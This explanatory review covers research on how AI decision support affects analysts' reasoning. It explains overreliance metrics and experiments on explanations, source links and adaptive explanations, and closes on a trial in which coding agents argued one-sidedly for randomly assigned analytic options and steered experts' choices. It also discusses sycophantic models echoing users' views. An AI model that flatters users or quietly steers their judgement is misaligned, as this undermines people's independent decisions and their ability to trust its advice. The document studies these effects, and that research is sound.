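# How the design of AI decision support affects analysts' reasoning and overreliance

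## How do analysts use AI advice, and how is overreliance measured?

AI decision support is software that gives a person recommendations, explanations, arguments or estimates but leaves the decision to them. Many of its users are analysts, who draw judgements from incomplete or conflicting evidence and report them to decision-makers. They work in intelligence agencies, armed forces, cybersecurity centres, ministries and company data teams. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice from the system, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires telling them apart.

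Researchers study how the form of the advice affects this ability. The same system can give a bare answer, explain it, argue for it, or discuss it as a colleague would. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of experiments on AI-assisted decisions to around 2020. Most of those experiments used systems that predict a single label, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", and the standard measures still reflect this.

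### The analyst's work and where AI enters it

Analysts typically answer questions such as whether a neighbouring state will attack within a month or who broke into a company's network. They form hypotheses, judge how far to trust each source, and report a conclusion and how sure they are of it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, assess plausible alternative hypotheses, and use reasoning techniques that reveal and mitigate bias. It also defines probability terms such as "likely" (55 to 80%) and "very likely" (80 to 95%).

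The directive separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence describes how solid the evidence and logic behind a judgement are, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Experimenters use the word differently, for the probability a person gives to their own answer being right. According to a research note from NIU, the US National Intelligence University, some earlier estimates used confidence language without explaining it, including the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in a 2004 law, a check on whether intelligence products properly express their uncertainty.

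Analysts now use AI at almost every step of their work. Language models translate and summarise reports, suggest hypotheses and draft text, while other systems rank security alerts or pick out vehicles in satellite images. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes several military systems already in use, including the American Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with data from many sources to identify targets. With it, twenty people in units of the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran, where it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

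Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversation with a language model also shapes, over many turns, how a user frames a problem and which ideas come up at all. This influence is harder to see than a target recommendation. For example, an analyst who asks a model to list the possible explanations for a troop movement has accepted some advice before the model recommends anything.

### Three biases

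Confirmation bias means seeking and overweighting evidence that fits what one already believes. An analyst who suspects a particular hacking group may ask an assistant only for evidence that points to that group. A language model can make this worse because many models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people may then mistake the model's repetition of their own opinion for independent support.

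Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or number a person sees. The anchor can be the analyst's own draft or an agency's last published assessment. ODNI tells analysts not to let previous judgements unduly constrain them when new developments call for a change. An AI's estimate also becomes an anchor if the analyst sees it before forming a view.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the user acts on a wrong recommendation. Users have few reasons to keep checking a reliable system, and a review of earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy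 varied.

These biases can cause opposite errors. Automation bias leads an analyst to accept wrong advice, whereas an analyst anchored on a first opinion may dismiss correct advice. Dismissing good automated advice in favour of one's own judgement is called algorithm aversion, and Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes. In 1988 its combat system correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. A design that makes analysts warier of the machine can therefore lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice, so an experiment has to count both errors.

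### Structured analytic techniques

Long before language models, intelligence agencies used structured analytic techniques to counter bias. These are step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists all the hypotheses as columns of a table and all the evidence as rows, then marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well helps little, so the analyst gives more attention to evidence that fits some better than others. The analyst then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Finally, the analyst notes which future events would change the conclusion.

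The evidence that the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) works is mixed. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 working analysts at a UK intelligence organisation to train in and use ACH or to work without it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 items of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. ACH made the analysts more thorough, with 23 of the 25 trained analysts identifying all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the 25 untrained analysts. But only 3 of the trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained. ACH gives no guidance on such starting probabilities. Nine of 25 trained analysts picked the most probable tribe, as did 8 of 24 untrained analysts.

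The untrained analysts also showed less confirmation bias than the theory of ACH assumes. Of the 20 whose method the researchers could classify, 16 weighed evidence for and against, and 4 relied on supporting evidence alone. A companion paper on the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), reported that the ACH group gave less coherent probabilities and was marginally less accurate. The experiment used one artificial task and fifty analysts who averaged about a year in the job, so it cannot settle whether ACH is useful. It does show that a sensible procedure for correcting bias can change how analysts work without improving their answers. The same may be true of AI systems that automate the idea by showing analysts contrary evidence.

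### The two-stage design

To measure how advice changes a judgement, researchers need to know what the judgement would have been without it. Most experiments use a procedure from older research on human advisers, in which a person answers, sees advice, and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. They had to select the features that the AI had highlighted, which showed whether they had read the explanation, before making a final prediction and rating their confidence again.

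If an analyst and an AI both end up at "yes", a researcher needs the analyst's first answer, given before the advice, to tell whether the analyst followed the advice or would have said "yes" anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them used two-stage or multi-stage procedures. It also found that 20 of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, so the method is much better established than its results for professionals.

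In two-stage experiments, people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that people may anchor their second answer on their first, and that in many real settings nobody records an independent human judgement before the AI's output arrives. An analyst who sees a recommendation on opening a case has no first answer to anchor on, so two-stage experiments may understate how often such an analyst would follow a wrong recommendation.

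For questions with a right and a wrong answer, two shares sum up the result:

- **Wrong answers corrected** = the number of wrong first answers that the person changes to the AI's right answer, divided by all wrong first answers for which the AI was right.
- **Right answers kept** = the number of right first answers that the person keeps against the AI's wrong answer, divided by all right first answers for which the AI was wrong.

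*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and many other papers call the share of wrong answers corrected "relative AI reliance" and the share of right answers kept "relative self-reliance". Both equal 1 for a person who always distinguishes correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. Reporting the measures separately distinguishes a person who always follows the AI (1 and 0) from one who never does (0 and 1), since both would have the same average.

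Numerical judgements need a different measure, since an analyst can move part of the way towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far an analyst moves from a first estimate toward the advice. An analyst who first puts the chance of a coup at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 70%, and settles on 46% has moved 16 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the analyst adopted it fully. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, reports weights of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The calculation left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, because dividing by a small gap produces extreme ratios, and it cut off values below 0 and above 1. Weight of advice cannot show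 overreliance by itself because it measures only influence. A weight of 0.4 is too low if the AI's estimate was right and too high if it was badly wrong.

Confidence has its own test. A person is well calibrated if the judgements he or she holds with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A simpler summary is

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

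with both in percentage terms. The summary can hide faults that cancel out. An analyst who is too sure about hard cases and too hesitant about easy ones may show no overconfidence on average and still be poorly calibrated. Seven-point scales cause a further difficulty: they show whether confidence rose after the advice, but nobody can subtract an accuracy of 70% from a rating of 5.

### One hundred judgements

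In a hypothetical example of how the measures relate, an analyst makes 100 yes-or-no judgements, sees an AI's answer to each, and answers again. When the AI agrees with the analyst's first answer, the analyst keeps it.

| First answer and AI advice | Cases | What the analyst does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | Keeps the shared answer | 55 |
| Only the analyst right | 15 | Switches to the AI in 9, holds firm in 6 | 6 |
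| Only the AI right | 25 | Switches to the AI in 20, holds firm in 5 | 20 |
| Neither right | 5 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 81 |

The analyst alone would have scored 70% (55 + 15) and the AI alone 80% (55 + 25). Together they scored 81%. An analyst who could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right would have scored 95%, missing only the five cases where neither was right.

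The team is more accurate than either the analyst or the AI alone, but accuracy doesn't show how often the AI's advice led the analyst to a wrong answer. The analyst corrected 20 of 25 wrong answers (80%) but kept only 6 of 15 right ones (40%), abandoning a correct judgement on the AI's advice in the other nine cases. If the analyst's mean confidence in the final answers is 90%, the analyst is overconfident by 9 percentage points, and readers will think the reports are more reliable than they are.

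The overreliance rate in this example depends on the definition used. Raees and Papangelis describe an older count that treats every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. By that count, the analyst overrelied in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 70%. Those 14 include the nine switches and the five cases where both were wrong from the start. The two-stage shares exclude those five because the analyst would have made the same mistake alone, so the rate falls to 9 in 15, or 60%. Both counts are valid, so a reader who compares overreliance rates from two papers has to check that both papers counted the same cases.

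The example also shows why following advice and judging advice are different skills. The analyst switched in 29 of the 40 disagreements. If those switches had been random, expected accuracy would have been about 77%. If they had included all 25 cases where the AI was right and only 4 where it was wrong, the best possible result for 29 switches, accuracy would have been 91%. So of the 14 points between the analyst's 81% and the ideal 95%, 10 were lost by switching in the wrong cases and 4 by switching too often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises a similar split between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell the cases apart. Its benchmark is a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The distinction matters in practice because a warning label might change how often analysts follow the AI without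 helping them see when it is wrong.

The share of right answers kept rests on just 15 of the 100 cases, so a single changed answer moves it by almost seven points. The more accurate the AI, the fewer such cases there are. Experimenters can add errors to the AI's advice to get enough cases, but participants who see frequent errors may become more watchful than users of a system that seldom fails, who are the most prone to automation bias.

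### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Papers on AI advice often report that a design raised trust, agreement with the AI, or decision accuracy. These are separate results, and none of them shows that reliance was appropriate.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires that ask how far people agree with statements such as "the AI is trustworthy". Reliance is what people then do with the system's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also play a part. An overworked analyst may accept the output of a system they distrust, and an analyst who trusts a system may still overrule it on a familiar subject. A friendlier interface could therefore raise trust scores without changing any of the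 100 answers above.

The agreement rate measures behaviour, but it includes every case where the analyst and the AI thought alike from the start. In the example, the analyst ends up agreeing with the AI 89 times, but had already reached the same answer before seeing the advice in 60 of those cases. The rate also doesn't show which recommendations the person accepted. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates the extremes with an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. They score 100% if they overrule only its wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they overrule only correct ones.

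Accuracy is a more relevant measure, but it can rise for the wrong reason. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that when an AI is better than chance, a design may improve decisions merely by getting people to follow the AI more. The table below uses the same 100 judgements and changes only how readily the analyst switches to the AI's answer.

| Analyst's behaviour | Agreement with the AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Final accuracy |
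|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example (switches in 20 of 25 and 9 of 15) | 89% | 80% | 40% | 81% |
| Follows more (24 of 25 and 12 of 15) | 96% | 96% | 20% | 82% |
| Follows less (12 of 25 and 1 of 15) | 73% | 48% | 93% | 81% |

The analyst who follows the AI more often is the most accurate of the three but the worst at noticing its mistakes. If the AI's performance drops because an adversary has learned to deceive it or conditions no longer match its training data, that analyst's performance drops too. The analyst who follows the AI less often is as accurate as the one in the original example but has the opposite weakness, rejecting too much correct advice, and needs different help. Yet Raees and Papangelis found that accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

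### When no answer is known to be right

All the shares above can be calculated only when the correct answers are known, and analysts often work without them. ODNI asks analysts to write clearly enough that others can assess their accuracy "when all necessary information is available", but for many questions that information arrives years later or never. A forecast of what would have happened under a different policy cannot be checked against an actual outcome. A data analyst may have several defensible ways to model the same figures, each leading to a somewhat different conclusion.

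If an analyst adopts the AI's choice when no answer is known to be correct, researchers cannot score this as overreliance, because they cannot show that the choice was wrong. Deference is a better word for it. Researchers can measure deference by randomly assigning the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI recommends model A to half of a group of analysts and model B to the other half. If 60% of the first half and 40% of the second choose A, then recommending A rather than B raised the share choosing A by 20 percentage points. This difference measures how much the recommendation influenced analysts, but not whether they should have followed it.

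Even this measure is hard to apply to language models, because their output seldom comes down to one choice. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts a model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on the model. They suggest judging reliance by outcomes, such as whether users reached their goal, even if that means waiting days or weeks to find out. That works better for someone planning a trip than for an analyst whose forecast covers the next five years. They also suggest recording what people do to verify the output, such as opening its sources, which is easier to apply to analytic work. Two analysts can adopt the same recommendation, one after reading the underlying reports and the other after reading only the AI's summary, and a record of their choices alone would not distinguish them.

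## Do explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad?

Designers add explanations to AI advice hoping that people will notice when the reasons are bad. Suppose a system flags an employee's login as malicious because it came from a foreign country. An analyst who sees that reason and knows that the employee is travelling can dismiss the alert. If the alert showed only the word "malicious", the analyst couldn't check the system's reasoning.

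The rival account is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and accept more of the system's advice, right or wrong. Two-stage experiments can tell these accounts apart. If explanations help people judge advice, those who first disagreed with the AI should switch to its answer more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If explanations only make the system look competent, people should switch more often in both cases. The difference between the two rates measures how well people discriminate:

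gap = switch rate when the AI is right − switch rate when the AI is wrong

In the earlier example of 100 judgements, the two rates were 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. Someone who switches at random has an expected gap of zero, however often they switch.

"Explanation" means different things in different experiments. With a system that predicts a label, it is usually a display of the inputs that most influenced the prediction, such as a student's grades. With a language model, it is the text after the answer that gives reasons to believe it. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached the answer.

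### Early experiments

Explanations looked promising at first because, in early studies, people who received AI advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone was even more accurate in these studies. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%, so anything that made people follow the AI more would have raised their scores.

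Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 online participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. But adding an explanation to the AI's answer and confidence level did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

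Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues then found a task where explanations did help (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). In five studies, 731 online participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, usually with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the error.

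The drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 cells) but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") worked no better than showing the answer alone. In a small follow-up, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

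### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how much effort it takes to accept the advice, check the explanation, or solve the problem alone. Accepting the advice takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation changes behaviour only if checking it is much easier than solving the problem, as it was when the explanation was a line through a large maze. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

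A hypothetical example compares the time spent checking the AI's answers with the time lost to its errors. An analyst needs 20 minutes to work out an answer alone, a wrong answer causes an hour of extra work later, and the AI is wrong in one case out of five. For simplicity, the analyst makes no mistakes when working alone, and checking catches every error.

| What the analyst does | Average cost per case |
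|---|---|
| Accepts the advice unchecked | 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes |
| Solves the case alone | 20 minutes |
| Checks an explanation for 15 minutes, and solves the case alone if it fails | 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 19 minutes |
| Checks an explanation for 3 minutes, and solves the case alone if it fails | 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 minutes |

The analyst has good reason to ignore the 15-minute explanation and use the 3-minute one. But if the AI is wrong in only 1 of 20 cases, accepting its advice unchecked takes up 3 minutes on average, and even the quick check takes up 4. A busy analyst would then stop checking. If a mistake took up ten hours instead of one, though, every kind of checking in the table would save time, even with the more reliable AI.

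### Text, charts and highlights

More recent experiments have varied the format of the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 paid online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw grades, family background and tuition debts, made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction, and then predicted again. The AI was right about 11 of the students. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each item in the record had influenced the AI's prediction, shown as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

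Participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%. Text and bar charts made people significantly more likely to switch than no explanation did, but highlights had no significant effect. Because participants also switched to wrong answers, some of the extra switching did little to help.

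| Participants and format | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all formats | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| New to AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 points |
| Experienced with AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14 points |
| Experienced with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6 points |

Text explanations persuaded people new to AI but gave them almost no help in telling right advice from wrong. Experienced users were less persuaded, but they were no better than the overall average at telling right advice from wrong. These subgroup figures are descriptive, and some rest on few cases. The groups with highlights or no explanation took part in an earlier round, where the researchers scripted the AI's predictions, while the text and chart groups saw a real model's output. Some of the difference between formats may come from that change.

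The text group spent about four times as long on the final decision as the group without explanations, but longer reading did not guarantee better judgement. Many participants hardly read at all, and in 45% of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. When Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and participants generally decided about twice as fast when the AI agreed with them. Explanations may therefore get the least attention when the person and the AI have made the same mistake.

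### Explanation styles for security analysts

In Rajhans (2025), *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, 12 working security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background classified alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. Each person classified 16 alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. One style, the counterfactual, described what would have changed the AI's recommendation. For example, it might state that an alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. Sliders let participants try out some of these changes.

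| Explanation style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The last two styles did significantly better than the others but did not differ significantly from each other. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted written rationales without questioning them, which fits the results for newcomers in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

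The accuracy figures cannot show whether participants got better at rejecting wrong advice, because Rajhans does not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. Every version of the dashboard also included some explanation, so the study cannot compare explained advice with unexplained advice. Trust scores rose in the same order as accuracy, from 54 to 78 out of 100. If the AI was usually right, participants who just followed it more often would have produced the same pattern. Each accuracy figure also rests on only 96 judgements, half of them by students.

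### Trust and shifted responsibility

An explanation may have opposing effects at once, as Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. The AI was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data until it was right only half the time. About half the participants saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. Afterwards, all participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning seemed, how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

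The researchers then estimated how harmful switches related to perceived transparency, the rating of how clear the reasoning seemed. In a harmful switch, a participant gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. A positive number in the table means that higher transparency ratings went with more harmful switches.

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
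| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among participants with equal trust in the AI and the same view of who was responsible, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But participants who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Overall, clearer reasoning was associated with more switches of both kinds, as the rival account predicts. The total effect on helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, was +0.174, almost the same as the total effect on harmful switches.

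All these paths start from a survey rating. The experiment randomised only the explanation, whose correlation with harmful switches (0.105) was too weak to distinguish from zero with 200 people. Participants gave their ratings after the tasks, so those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify doing so. The account of shifted responsibility is plausible and matters for analysts, who have to answer for their reports. But the experiment does not show that adding an explanation causes more harmful switches.

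### Explanations, source links and contradictions

A language model can support its answer with reasons, links to sources, or both. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of reasons and sources in a preregistered experiment with 308 online participants. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one prepared answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants gave no answer before seeing Theta's, so the results measure how often they agreed with Theta, not how often they switched to its answer.

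| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Source links | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Explanation and source links | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

The difference in the first row is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases. Source links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

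Whether adding explanations to links improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that was right half the time, participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and explanations. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, adding explanations would improve accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would answer 69% of questions correctly with links alone and 74% with both. An organisation that judged the two designs by accuracy would then choose to include explanations, even though its staff would be worse at noticing errors with them.

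Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they opened at least one link and 24% of the time if they opened none. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were. The links in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite sources that don't support the answer or don't exist. Such citations could make a wrong answer look more credible to someone who doesn't open them.

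In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people handle false statements by AI systems. They found that nearly every study measured reliance, but far fewer measured whether people became suspicious or tried to verify the answer. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

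An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. In one wrong answer, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assign contradictions at random. They occurred in the explanations for just three questions, which may have differed in other ways. None accompanied a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject good advice.

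### Explanations only when trust is low

If explanations make people more likely to follow the AI's advice, they may be most useful when people trust it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions (30 per condition) and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms (20 per condition). In most of the experiments, a program simulated the AI adviser. It drew a confidence level for each problem, then gave a right or wrong answer at random, with odds tied to that level. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the explanations in advance.

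Participants worked through 30 problems in a two-stage design. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The rating helped predict their next decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

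Srinivasan and Thomason then showed a supporting explanation only after a trust rating of 4 or below. In those low-trust cases, underreliance fell by 13 to 31% compared with a group that never saw explanations, and final accuracy rose by 10 to 19%. Showing explanations every time helped less and lowered the doctors' accuracy. When trust was above 8, the researchers showed reasons the AI might be wrong, and overreliance fell by 10 to 23%.

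With the supporting explanations, the sum of underreliance and overreliance fell by 9 to 38%. That sum equals 100% minus the gap between how often participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, so they got better at telling the two apart and did not just follow the AI more often. Results pointed in the same direction in a follow-up with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 laypeople per condition. When trust was very low or very high, the gap was 32 points with adaptive explanations and 17 without.

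The evidence for this approach is still preliminary. Explanations can change how often people's trust becomes low, so low-trust moments may not be comparable across groups. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the pause may account for some of the benefit. The system would also need to know how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from past interactions, and none identified low or high trust reliably. The system could ask users to rate their trust after every case, but participants based their ratings on immediate feedback about the right answer, which intelligence analysts seldom get.

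### What the reader has to be able to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. It draws a comparison with problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. Colouring a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection. A route through a maze is also quicker to check than to find, as is a passage from a trusted document that answers a factual question.

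A display of the inputs that most influenced a model's prediction usually doesn't let people check whether the prediction is right. Even a perfectly accurate display can show that the model gave great weight to a student's poor grades without showing whether the student will drop out. Someone judging a single case needs evidence about that case, though the display may help an engineer repair the model.

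Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by this rule. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations did not clearly produce such a gain. These results fit the rule well, but they are weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known.

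A failed check also has limits, because the AI's conclusion may still be right. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. Similarly, an analyst who finds that a cited report does not support the AI's conclusion has lost one reason to believe it, and should return to the question before adopting the opposite view.

Many of an analyst's questions have answers that can't be checked the way a route through a maze can. No explanation can let an analyst verify today that a neighbouring state will attack within a month. But an explanation can separate the claims that the analyst can check now from the inference that remains a matter of judgement. The analyst can open the cited report, look for the vehicles in the satellite image, and ask whether the same evidence fits a military exercise equally well. Rajhans's counterfactuals may have helped for a similar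 reason, since they pointed to specific facts, such as whether an address was on a threat list.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose moving away from explanations constructed after the fact and having qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. An analyst could use such tests to learn how often the system is right about a given kind of question and decide how much to rely on it overall. The analyst would still need checkable evidence to find out whether a particular answer is wrong.

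## What happens when the AI argues for one answer?

Checkable evidence can expose a wrong answer, but many of an analyst's choices have no single right answer. An AI assistant that favours one defensible option can argue for it using only true statements, so an analyst who checks every claim will find no errors.

An AI assistant makes a one-sided argument when it recommends an option and gives only the reasons in its favour. It could instead set out both sides or argue against the analyst's own view, but a user who asks what to do will often get a one-sided argument.

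### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The paper behind that post, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested the assumption in a randomised trial. In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what, worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

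The analysts had to find out whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and recommend what the cooperative should do with the programme. The data were observational. Nobody had assigned farms to the programme at random, so the farms that joined may already have differed from the others.

Each analyst had to make four analytical choices to reach a recommendation, and each choice had two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options, and a Ukrainian news report, OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

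| Choice | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Two ways of weighting the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only farms in the programme | 81% |

Levels adjustment compares the productivity of farms inside and outside the programme, after correcting for recorded differences between them. It goes wrong if the farms also differ in ways nobody recorded. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group improved over the same period. It goes wrong if the farms that joined would have improved faster anyway. An analyst often can't tell from the data which problem is worse.

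These choices can decide the recommendation. The analysts had a threshold for their estimate, a productivity gain of 3 to 4%. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 6% but also raises farms' operating costs per hectare by 5%. Yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1% (1.06 / 1.05 = 1.0095), so the programme meets the threshold if productivity is measured per hectare but not if it is measured per unit of cost. A cooperative that is short of land has reason to prefer the per-hectare measure, and one that is short of money has reason to prefer the cost measure.

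For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that the researchers told the agents to argue for the assigned option without distorting the data, and to change position if the evidence contradicted it.

The coin flip assigns methods at random, which is necessary for measuring deference. Because the coin's picks are unrelated to the methods' merits, any systematic match between those picks and the analysts' choices must come from the agent.

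### From 86% to 72 points

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because a coin flip determined which option the agent argued for, and an analyst who ignored the agent would still have chosen that option about half the time.

A coin flip determined whether an analyst's agent favoured option A or option B. Analysts chose A about 86% of the time when their agent favoured A and about 14% of the time when it favoured B. The effect is the difference, about 72 percentage points.

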